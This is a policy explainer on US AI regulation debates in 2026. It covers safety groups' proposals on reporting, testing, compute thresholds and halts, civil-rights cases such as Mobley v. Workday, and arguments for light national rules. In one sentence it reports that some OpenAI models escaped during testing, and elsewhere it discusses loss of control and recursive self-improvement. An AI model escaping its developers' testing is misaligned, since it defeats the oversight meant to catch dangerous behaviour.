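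Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit led by the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, wants developers to give the government evidence about how AI is being used to improve AI. Nobody outside the companies knows whether this will lead to runaway acceleration or stall, because the evidence comes from systems that developers use internally and have reasons to keep private. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) would require them to report this evidence every quarter, including how much computing power they devote to autonomous AI research and how much of the output a human checks.

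ARI's answer is a good argument for testing and reporting, but a much weaker one for a ban on superintelligence. If the danger turns out to be imaginary, testing and reporting will have wasted some staff time at companies with billions in revenue, and the reports will help show that the fears were wrong. A ban could delay medical treatments and economic growth that would benefit many people, so its supporters need much more confidence that the danger is real.

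### From published plans to a halt

ARI is one of several nonprofits that campaign for AI safety laws. Encode, which began as a youth organisation, co-sponsored California's SB 53. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) organised a 2023 statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, the stricter predecessor to SB 53. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the campaign groups ControlAI and PauseAI want to stop the development of superintelligence. Anthropic supports some binding rules that would apply to the models it builds.

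| Demand | What it would do | Some of its supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Make a developer write down its tests and limits, and follow them | Encode, CAIS, ARI, Anthropic |
| Incident reporting | Make a developer tell the government about serious failures | Encode, CAIS, ARI, Anthropic |
| Mandatory outside testing | Let independent experts examine models and safety practices | Encode, CAIS, ARI, Anthropic |
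| Power to block | Let officials or a court stop a dangerous model | ARI, Anthropic |
| Licensing | Forbid release until the government approves | OpenAI's Sam Altman, in Senate testimony in 2023 |
| Speed limits | Restrict how fast AI can improve AI | Amodei |
| Halt | Forbid anyone to build superintelligence | FLI, MIRI, ControlAI, PauseAI |

The mildest demands resemble existing state law, but ARI wants a federal regulator to decide what a safety framework must contain. The regulator would set minimum standards for five kinds of risk: biological, nuclear and similar weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control. Each developer would have to specify which test results would require it to act. The regulator could raise the required level of safety over time but never lower it.

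Whether an incident-reporting rule would catch anything depends on which incidents it covers. The framework Anthropic (2026) published in June would give developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". It defines that term much as California does, so the break-in at Hugging Face a month later might well have gone unreported under Anthropic's rules too. In a May letter to Trump, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked for reports of "near misses" as well, whether or not the company has released the model. Carson's example was the unauthorised access to Anthropic's Mythos in April, which checks before a public release could not have prevented.

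Both organisations want outside testing, but they differ on who should do it. Under Anthropic's plan, each large developer would have six months to engage an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the company's unredacted risk report, test its most capable models and publish any disagreement with its conclusions. Anthropic acknowledges that companies might shop around for a lenient evaluator, and suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

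ARI would start with government examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of big banks, because it sees no healthy market of private evaluators yet. The examiners would check whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough, while auditors under Illinois's law will check only whether the developer follows it. Private firms could later take over part of the work, paid through a fund run by the regulator, but officials would always judge whether a framework is adequate. This plan would demand more of the government, which would have to compete with AI companies for experts.

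Letting the government block models raises the same fear of arbitrary power that the export controls on Anthropic did in June. Under ARI's proposal, senior officials named in the statute could immediately halt a model's training, internal use or release, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under one of several options Anthropic offers lawmakers, an agency could act only on specific violations, such as a missing risk report or an evaluation that finds a significant risk of catastrophe, and would have to sue for a remedy. OpenAI's proposal is weaker on this point because its outside evaluator could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

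Licensing goes further than a power to block, because a company has to wait for permission before it releases a model. This difference matters to advocates. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July, would let the government halt a model, but in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson objected that companies would still make the first decision about releasing a dangerous one. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, was more positive, calling the bill "very much a step in the right direction" in *What They’re Saying*, a collection of favourable comments published by the office of Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors.

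Since September the debate has moved on to the speed of development. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing" as controlling when developers in a country, or worldwide, build AI above a given level of ability. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks for legislation with "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Lotz reports that, as a first voluntary step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. The wait gives people a chance to examine a model before it helps to design its successor, but two weeks is not long for that, and no law requires Anthropic to keep its promise.

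California may be the first to turn the idea into law. On 18 November a report commissioned by Newsom recommended giving the state authority to "cap" recursive self-improvement and to order emergency shutdowns. Hashim and colleagues write that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to start working with the legislature on the recommendations in January. They also mention a simpler tool, a limit on the percentage of a company's computing power that can go to research and development.

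Supporters of a halt think that slowing down isn't enough. In October 2025 FLI organised a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. A ban in one country would leave others free to continue, so supporters want an international agreement. The United States and China could lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs and restricts dangerous research, while keeping today's AI applications available. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners use them, so neither government would have to take the other's word, but both would have to let the inspectors in. Amodei rejects a halt, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

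### Computing power as a threshold

A legislature can't list dangerous models in advance, so bills usually define whom they cover by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. For a model with a simple design, one trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens, this gives 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 10^26 operations, which is the threshold in the three state laws.

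The main advantage of this number is that a company can calculate it before training begins, so it knows whether the law will apply. Training at this scale is also so expensive that universities and most start-ups stay exempt.

But a fixed compute threshold becomes a less reliable measure of ability each year. ARI concedes that compute is an "imperfect proxy", because better methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using 10^25 after a little more than three years. Training compute also doesn't measure the ability that developers add after training, by letting a model "think" for longer or by adding scaffolding, the software through which it uses tools and works on long tasks.

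For this reason, Carson's letter recommended regulating developers according to what they spend and earn. Rules for developers can also cover how a company protects its models and uses them internally. A rule that applies only on release would have missed the OpenAI models that escaped during testing. The proposals nonetheless combine compute and money in different ways:

| Proposal | Training compute | Size of the company |
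|---|---|---|
| State laws, main duties | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million in yearly revenue |
| ARI, May 2026 | No fixed number | $100 million a year on compute for frontier training, or $500 million in AI revenue |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | More than 10^25 operations | More than $500 million in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research |
| ARI, August 2026 | At least 10^26 operations | At least $100 million a year on training |

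Tests based on money can also become outdated. ARI's August version applies only to companies that meet both tests, so it would not cover a developer that found a cheap way to match today's best models. One defence is that by then other people will have had years to prepare for what such models can do. This argument is more convincing for cyberattacks, where defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses, than for biological weapons.

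Both ARI and Anthropic expect that the law may eventually need to define covered models by what they can do. Capabilities are the real concern, but someone would have to test a model to find out whether the law required testing it, so a compute threshold will probably remain useful as a trigger for initial tests. Anthropic wants an agency to review the criteria at least once a year, and ARI also wants regular reviews. An agency with that power could lower the compute threshold as training methods improve, without waiting for Congress to amend the statute.

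### The November 2026 statement on Anthropic

Anthropic's place among safety advocates is disputed. On 18 November, the day before the company's shares began trading, CAIS released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers accuse Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The statement had more than 1,000 signers by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

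The signers include the heads of CAIS, FLI, MIRI, ControlAI and PauseAI. They also include Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Rumman Chowdhury, who works on harms from existing AI. The statement doesn't propose a bill, and the signers would be unlikely to agree on one.

The charge that Anthropic weakened its pledges has a clear basis. In February the company dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, which is one of the CAIS complaints that Constantin (2026) lists in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. The charge about lobbying is harder to judge. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, points out that Anthropic opposed SB 1047 and later endorsed the far weaker SB 53. But after legislators amended SB 1047, the company told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Its June framework would also bind Anthropic more tightly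 than any state law does, while exempting small competitors.

Some of the criticism has come from Anthropic's own staff. Jacob Coxon resigned in September, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). On 19 November, MIRI's president, Nate Soares, responded to the company's central defence in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, writing as So8res (2026). Leaders of AI companies say that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. Soares isn't sure whether that could justify taking part, but he is certain that anyone who makes this argument must do everything possible to change the circumstances that make racing seem necessary.

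In his November essay, Amodei defends what he calls a "Race to the Top". When Anthropic adopts a good safety practice, he argues, it attracts talented people, and competitors copy the practice to win them back. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". His disagreement with critics depends largely on which effect is bigger. In Anthropic's favour, Amodei promised in September to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and he writes that the White House accord later that month called for similar steps across the industry. METR's estimate that the company's progress has doubled in speed supports his critics.

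The list of signers may understate how many safety groups side with the critics. According to Hashim and colleagues, CAIS director Dan Hendrycks wrote in a post that "numerous" groups had privately agreed with the statement but feared losing relationships or future funding if they signed. He didn't name the groups in the post, so outsiders can't tell how many there are.

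## What AI ethics advocates want: rules for harms already happening

AI ethics advocates argue that AI is already harming people. They include civil rights organisations, trade unions, privacy campaigners, child-safety groups and researchers who study the technology industry. Software influences who gets a job, a home, a loan or a public benefit, and whom the police arrest. The people affected often can't see these decisions or challenge them. Ethics advocates blame the employers, agencies and technology companies behind the software as well as the software itself, so they want laws that give people rights against those organisations.

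### Decisions people can't see or challenge

In 2016 Arkansas stopped letting nurses decide how much home care its disabled residents needed and began using a formula instead. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32, and the nurse who assessed her couldn't explain why. Kevin De Liban, a legal aid lawyer, sued the state. The lawsuit revealed that the software handled cerebral palsy wrongly, an error that affected hundreds of people and might otherwise never have been found. In 2018 a judge ordered Arkansas to stop using the formula.

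Ethics advocates see the same problem in private markets. In TheGrio's *Democrats introduce AI Civil Rights Act to protect Black Americans* (2025), Representative Summer Lee imagines an algorithm rejecting a single mother with steady work who applies for a home, leaving her with no landlord to ask for a reason.

The best evidence comes from hiring. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), explains in *Our Tech, Our Future* (Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues, 2026) that AI can repeat past discrimination because it makes predictions from historical data. Removing race from the data doesn't solve this, because a person's college or postcode can reveal their race.

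Federal agencies have used a rule of thumb for such cases since 1978. A selection method has an "adverse impact" if it passes one group at less than four-fifths of the most successful group's rate. If a program recommends 50% of white applicants, for example, it should recommend at least 40% of Black applicants.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani and Bana, 2026) studied 4 million job applications that one vendor's algorithms had screened. About 26% of applications from Black applicants and about 15% of those from Asian applicants went to positions where the screening had an adverse impact on their group under US standards. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for rejection from all ten, more than chance would produce. Applying to another company may not help when many employers buy from the same vendor.

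Adverse impact doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, because the employer can still show that the method measures something the job requires. But applicants can't challenge the method on these grounds unless they know the disparity exists.

Police can jail innocent people when they rely on mistaken facial recognition matches. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches after software wrongly matched his driving licence photo to a shop's video of the thief. They held him for about 30 hours.

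Chatbots can cause harm even when they aren't used to make decisions about people. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, 72% of American teenagers said they had used an AI companion at least once. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. She testified about his death before a Senate subcommittee in September 2025.

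### Why they blame institutions as well as software

Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* describes how the two camps explain why AI systems fail. Safety researchers often think someone gave the system the wrong objective. Ethics researchers look at the institution around the system and ask whose interests the objective served. In the ethics researchers' view, a lender's program that learns from decades of unequal lending may be doing what its owner bought it to do.

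Some ethics advocates go further and see concentrated corporate power as the root of the problem. The *2025 Annual Report* (2026) of Data & Society, a nonprofit research organisation, states that such power "will not steer us toward a just future". AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* (2025) makes this argument most fully. Its contributors include De Liban and Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). According to Digital Government Hub's summary, the report argues that talk of human-level AI and of a race between nations distracts from the power a few large companies are gaining over workers and public services.

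AI Now is also sceptical of the catastrophes that safety advocates describe. In November 2026 its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, contrasted real safety concerns with "unsubstantiated extinction claims", according to the AI Now Institute. She pointed to the established methods engineers use to assess risk.

The argument about corporate power helps explain why customers and applicants have so little leverage over the companies that sell these systems. It is less useful for deciding what a hiring law should require, because small vendors can also sell biased programs, and breaking up a large vendor wouldn't make its program fair. The civil rights groups' demands are more specific.

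### From the 2022 Blueprint to today's demands

Many of these demands go back to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which Biden's White House published in October 2022. It set out five principles:

- automated systems should be safe and effective;
- they should not discriminate;
- people should have control over their data;
- people should know when a system is in use and why it reached a decision;
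- people should be able to turn to a human instead.

The Blueprint was not binding. In March 2024 Biden's budget office turned parts of it into requirements for federal agencies' own use of AI, and in April 2025 Trump's budget office replaced those requirements with its own. Neither set applied to private companies' own decisions.

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of over 240 national groups, wants Congress to make similar protections enforceable. In its *Civil Rights Letter to House Democratic AI Commission* (2026), it asks for mandatory bias testing, data protection, and strong enforcement and remedies. In a letter to the House Judiciary Committee, Montoya-Boyer (2025), a vice president at the coalition, also calls for independent audits and for companies to collect only the personal data they need.

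The coalition also wants Congress to write disparate-impact liability into law. Congress did this for race and sex discrimination in employment in 1991, but for housing and age discrimination, liability depends on the Supreme Court's interpretation of older statutes, which a future Court could change. A clear statute would prevent that, though it couldn't make an unwilling administration bring cases.

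Many ethics advocates want injured people to be able to sue. The AI Civil Rights Act, a Democratic bill, would let them. TheGrio reported that Damon Hewitt, who heads the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, joined the bill's sponsors when they introduced it in December 2025. Most safety proposals leave enforcement to officials, which makes more sense when the aim is to prevent one enormous disaster than when thousands of people each lose a job or a home.

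Advocates believe some uses of AI should be illegal. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has campaigned against face surveillance for years and endorsed a bill that would stop federal agencies from using facial recognition and similar biometric technology unless Congress specifically authorised it. Better testing would not resolve EPIC's objection, because a more accurate system would make wrongful arrests like Williams's less likely but would also make it easier for the government to track everyone who attends a protest. *Our Tech, Our Future* includes an essay by John C. Yang, a civil rights lawyer, on mass surveillance by immigration authorities and technology companies.

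Unions are most concerned about how employers use AI on their staff. In April 2026 the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, and dozens of other organisations wrote to Congress to praise bills on workplace surveillance and civil rights and ask for strong labour protections (Consumer Federation of America, 2026). The signers listed by the Economic Policy Institute include three safety groups: Encode, the Future of Life Institute and Americans for Responsible Innovation. Burrows wants workers to have a say before their employer adopts a system. She warns that wearable devices could collect information that reveals a disability.

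Common Sense Media concluded in 2025 that nobody under 18 should use AI companions. It sponsored a California bill, AB 1064, that would have kept minors away from companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of harm, such as encouraging suicide. Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025 because he feared it might amount to a total ban for minors. He signed narrower limits a year later.

AI Now wants to restrain the industry's growth as well as its products. It favours antitrust enforcement against the largest companies, and in April 2026 it published a guide for states and cities that want to stop the rapid expansion of AI data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models. In *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026), the institute calls a bill in Congress a "backdoor bailout" of the industry. It objects that the bill would speed up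 data centre construction in return for weak protection against higher electricity bills, and would take away local powers to resist that construction.

Most of these groups oppose preemption, the replacement of state law by federal law. In August 2026, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the National Urban League, UnidosUS and others asked for "a national standard" on AI in a joint statement, which the Leadership Conference published after a Senate committee meeting that the groups called a missed opportunity. That request is compatible with opposing preemption if the federal law is a floor, a minimum that states may exceed.

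### Mobley v. Workday

The most important test of how older civil rights law applies to AI is a lawsuit against Workday, which sells hiring software to employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, filed it in February 2023. According to *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (Lin, 2024), a ruling by federal judge Rita Lin, he alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. Another was allegedly for a job with the same requirements as the work he was already doing for the same company as a contractor.

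Mobley argues that software must have rejected him, and that it learned from biased data. His résumé lists a degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, and the year he graduated, 1995, so a program could have inferred his race and approximate age. Workday denies wrongdoing. It says its tools look only at qualifications and that employers make the decisions.

Mobley first had to show that he could sue a software company. Federal job discrimination law covers employers and employment agencies, and Workday said it was neither. Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024. That July she let an amended version proceed because the statutes count "any agent" of an employer as an employer, and a company can't avoid liability by handing its hiring to someone else. She rejected the claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had intended to discriminate, so the case now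 depends on disparate impact. The case would probably have ended with that ruling under a law that requires intent, such as Texas's AI act.

Later rulings widened the case:

- In May 2025 Lin let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. More than 15,000 people have joined.
- In March 2026 she ruled that applicants, and not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. As HR Dive (2026) notes, two federal appeals courts elsewhere have ruled the opposite way.
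- In June 2026 she allowed claims under California law by people outside the state, because Workday allegedly runs the tools from its headquarters there. She also let through a claim that the software treats gaps in employment as a sign of disability, according to Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*.
- In July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately, Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports.

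In September the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action, which would let them represent other applicants with similar claims. They cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). On 10 November Workday opposed certification and asked Lin to break up the age group. She will hear both sides on 9 March 2027, more than four years after Mobley sued. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

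Workday's latest arguments show a gap in existing law. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports the company's claim that, for most of the 15,000 people, there is "no evidence" that its AI ever scored them. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert couldn't analyse age because the data didn't include it. If the law had required notice, applicants would have known whether AI had scored them, and mandatory testing would have produced data on how different groups fared.

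Another of Workday's arguments is harder for the plaintiffs to answer. They describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. That could mean the AI made little difference, although their accounts can't show whether rejection rates differed.

The case also shows that federal support for such claims depends on the administration. The EEOC supported Mobley early on and cited its own guidance on AI. It later deleted that guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Since Trump's April 2025 order against disparate-impact enforcement, private plaintiffs and groups such as AARP, which represents older Americans, have had to defend the disparate-impact theory in court.

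### Whether the demands are too broad or too costly

Roytburg and Miller report that engineers often complain that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague to build into a system. Some of the camp's language is that vague, but its main demands are much less so. A company can calculate whether its software passes the four-fifths test, and Bommasani and Bana measured adverse impact across millions of applications.

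But a hiring tool can pass a bias audit overall and still systematically screen out some groups, according to Stanford research that Sellers reports. Suppose a program recommends 60% of Black applicants and 40% of white applicants for warehouse jobs, and the reverse for office jobs. If each group applies equally often for both kinds of job, the overall rates are identical, and an audit that combines the jobs finds nothing wrong. A useful law would have to require separate tests for each kind of job, which would cost more.

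On cost, Montoya-Boyer writes in *Our Tech, Our Future* that civil rights are "a catalyst for growth" because customers need to trust what they buy, but she gives no figures. Burrows answers more practically that employers already have to obey civil rights law and should test a tool on their own data and watch its effects. Listening to workers can also help employers judge whether the tool will raise productivity. Her argument is convincing for a company that screens thousands of people a year but less so for a small business. Colorado's abandoned 2024 act excused many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from its yearly assessments.

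Workday also objected to breadth, warning that the age claim might cover hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice", HR Dive reports. Advocates similarly argue that if AI affects decisions in many parts of life, a law that protects people from those decisions has to be broad too.

Some conservatives object to disparate-impact liability itself. Trump argued in his order that it pushes employers to hire by race to avoid lawsuits. Supporters reply that the law doesn't require equal results. An employer can keep a test that screens out more of one group if the job requires it, unless the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective and less discriminatory alternative. A cautious employer still has the incentive Trump described, but clear rules on what counts as adequate testing would probably reduce it.

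### Ethics and safety priorities side by side

The two camps showed their different priorities in June 2026, when two House members published a draft bill that would require audits of frontier developers and freeze some state laws for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that unions and consumer advocates objected. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

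| | AI ethics advocates | AI safety advocates |
|---|---|---|
| Main harm | Discrimination, surveillance, and harm to workers and children | Mass deaths or loss of control over AI |
| Regulated party | Employers, landlords, police and other deployers, and the companies that supply them | The few developers of the most powerful models |
| Trigger | Use of AI in an important decision or with vulnerable people | A model's training compute or abilities, or its developer's size |
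| Remedy | Explanation, appeal, compensation, and bans on some uses | Outside testing, incident reports, and power to stop a model |

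## The case for light rules or a single national standard

The Trump administration, many technology companies and their investors, and free-market scholars think safety and ethics advocates want too much regulation. Few of them want no rules at all. Some think existing law already covers the harm AI does, while others would accept new federal rules if they replaced state rules. Many also argue that heavy regulation would help China, or that parts of it would be unconstitutional. These arguments support different policies, and someone who accepts one may well reject another.

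### Existing law and company promises

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, has made one of the fullest arguments for relying on existing law. Its *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* points out that governments can already prosecute fraud, discrimination, unfair business practices and monopoly, whether or not the offender used AI. The firm thinks prosecutors may need training and money more than new statutes. It compares AI to computers, arguing that the law punishes people who use a computer to hurt others but doesn't dictate how to build one.

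The legislative framework the White House released in March 2026 would also leave oversight to existing agencies, according to Digital Health Insights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026). In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump as still opposed to regulation, and two weeks later he signed the voluntary accord with technology executives. The case for such pledges is that companies know their own models best and can change their practices much faster than Congress can change a law.

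Libertarians add that new statutes may be vague, or stricter than existing law. Reason Foundation's *Colorado’s attempt to regulate AI harms innovation, won’t protect consumers* warns that Colorado's 2024 act might have covered software that only filtered out incomplete job applications. It also objects that the act counted unequal results as discrimination, while most Colorado discrimination cases require proof of intent.

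The best reply is that older law works only if victims know what happened to them and someone is willing to bring a case. Derek Mobley has been suing Workday for almost four years, and under Trump's 2025 order federal agencies give cases like his low priority. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* partly answers this by asking Congress to give enforcement agencies more money, staff and technical expertise, and to fill any gaps they find in the law. That would help agencies win cases, but a rejected applicant still wouldn't know that software had scored her.

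The comparison with computers has limits too. Federal agencies check new drugs and aircraft before companies can sell them, because one defect can kill many people. a16z doubts that AI needs similar treatment, at least in cybersecurity, because AI strengthens defenders as well as attackers. That argument would be much weaker for biological weapons, since a vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute than a software patch.

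Even a16z wants some new federal law, including protections for minors and a federal office to test models for dangerous abilities. Its roadmap would also require developers of powerful models to publish basic facts, such as who built the model, when they released it, what it is for and which languages it supports. California already requires the largest developers to publish what they find when they test for catastrophic risks, but the roadmap would not.

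### One rule for fifty states

In his December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of 50 conflicting state ones. He argued that a patchwork of laws is hardest on start-ups. eWeek's *Trump Releases Federal AI Blueprint to Shape US Tech Policy* reports that the White House repeated the request in its March framework.

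Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, wants AI rules to be lighter as well as uniform. In 2025 he supported a moratorium on state AI laws, and that September he proposed the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal rules.

Matt Schruers heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents large technology companies. At a Washington event on 1 December 2026, he said that companies need a "harmonized national approach" and that preemption "for its own sake" was not the objective (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He cited online safety laws that require a company to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data it could use to do so. He warned that small firms might withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult.

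In his testimony to Congress at the hearing “AI at a Crossroads”, Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute cites aviation, railways, and food and drug safety as precedents for national rules. A Carnegie Endowment study (2025) found that one of Congress's main reasons for overriding state laws on new technologies was to keep conflicting rules from fragmenting a national industry. But in aviation and medicine, Congress also gave federal agencies strong powers over safety, so those precedents support a strict national standard at least as well as a light one. Thierer's other example, internet policy in the late 1990s, is a better precedent for light rules.

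Supporters of a national standard often cite the number of state bills, which exaggerates the problem. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, count more than 1,100 bills in 2025. Researchers cited in UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* found that nearly 400 of the 1,500 bills in a widely used database had nothing to do with AI. Of the 1,116 real AI bills introduced between 2020 and 2025, 175 became law. *Regulate, Promote, or Study?* (Langehennig and Roney, 2026) found that one in four state AI bills only sets up a task force, study or report.

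The state laws that passed vary most on chatbots. Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups, counts at least a dozen new chatbot laws in 2026 in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). Oregon lets individuals sue. Tennessee, by Engine's account, made it a serious felony to knowingly train AI to simulate human conversation or provide emotional support. A start-up with a tutoring chatbot could reasonably want Congress to settle what companies may build. The case for a national standard is weaker for frontier models, because New York and Illinois largely copied California.

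Critics of preemption can still support a federal law. At the December event, Alan Butler of EPIC said Congress should match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, wanted the federal government to handle catastrophic risks while states kept authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. If federal law only set a minimum, however, companies would still face different rules in different states.

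Some companies care more about uniform rules than about light ones. OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed licensing to senators in 2023, but in May 2025 he told them that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". Engine reports that OpenAI opposed SB 53 but in 2026 endorsed the stricter Illinois law, calling the approach "reverse federalism" because a few large states can in effect set a national standard.

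Meta has been more consistently hostile to regulation. In July 2025 it refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general AI models, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". But Zuckerberg signed Trump's voluntary accord a year later.

Some Republicans in Congress also accept binding rules if they are uniform and narrow. In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set national requirements for audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Franklin said it would cover only "the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models.

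### What compliance costs

The largest estimates come from groups that oppose broad AI regulation, and these estimates depend heavily on their assumptions. The Common Sense Institute (2025), a Colorado research group that promotes free enterprise, modelled the effects of the state's 2024 act, and Crenshaw and Richards extended its method to the whole country. California commissioned economists to estimate the effects of its rules on automated decisions, and Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute examines their estimate in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025).

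| Rules | Estimate | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 act, for companies using AI | About 40,000 fewer jobs in 2030 | Production costs rise by 1% in six industries |
| Colorado's 2024 act, for the technology sector | 30,359 fewer jobs in 2030 | The sector's contribution to growth falls by about 40% |
| Colorado's requirements applied nationwide | Up to 713,000 fewer jobs and $53.7 billion less output by 2030 | Productivity falls by 1% |
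| California's rules on automated decisions | $21,874 to $32,810 per business in the first year | Programmers need 240 to 360 hours |

The institute chose the 1% increase in costs partly because it had little data. For the technology sector, it borrowed a finding that the average amount raised in a European venture capital deal fell by 39.6% after the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect. When the institute applied that drop only to venture investment, it estimated a loss of 764 jobs. It reached its figure of 30,359 lost jobs by assuming a similar cut to the growth of Colorado's whole technology sector.

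It also made a smaller estimate, based on particular tasks, that Colorado would have 1,480 fewer jobs in 2030 if companies spent up to 10% more on human resources technology. The 10% is also a guess, but at least readers can see what the companies would be paying for.

Crenshaw and Richards write that the institute "projects" a 1% fall in productivity, but the institute took that figure from a study by the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, and the study had assumed it. The estimate of 713,000 jobs therefore depends on the assumption that the law would make the economy 1% less productive.

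Rinehart asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours needed to comply with the automated-decision rules. Their first-year answers ranged from 80 to 730 hours. California's economists consulted people in industry and multiplied hours by wages, a method that is easier to check. Their estimate could still be too low, since a small company may have to hire consultants who charge several times an employee's wage. Rinehart calls compliance estimates, including the official ones, "notoriously unreliable".

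His own totals also need caution. Using California's numbers, he puts the ten-year cost of the automated-decision rules at $18 billion to $28 billion. But California's numbers, $835 million in the first year and at most $250 million in each later year, add up to at most about $3.1 billion over ten years.

Reporting takes frontier developers little staff time. The Commerce Department estimated that its unfinished 2024 reporting rule would take a total of 5,000 hours a year across up to 15 companies. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or eight weeks of one person's work. Industry groups called the estimate far too low, but even ten times as much work would occupy fewer than two full-time employees at each company.

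The best evidence that regulation hurts small firms comes from Europe, where researchers could observe what happened after a law took effect. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025), Matt Perault and Jai Ramaswamy of a16z cite a study that found small companies' profits fell by 12% after GDPR, compared with less than 5% for large ones. GDPR covers almost every organisation that handles personal data, so the finding provides little evidence about laws that exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue, though it is a good reason to include such exemptions. Engine replies that start-ups building on the largest models are still affected by rules for those models.

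None of these job estimates subtracts the benefits of regulation. The Common Sense Institute acknowledges that it mostly left out effects on consumers, such as a qualified applicant getting a job that a biased program would have denied her.

### Moved companies and delayed products

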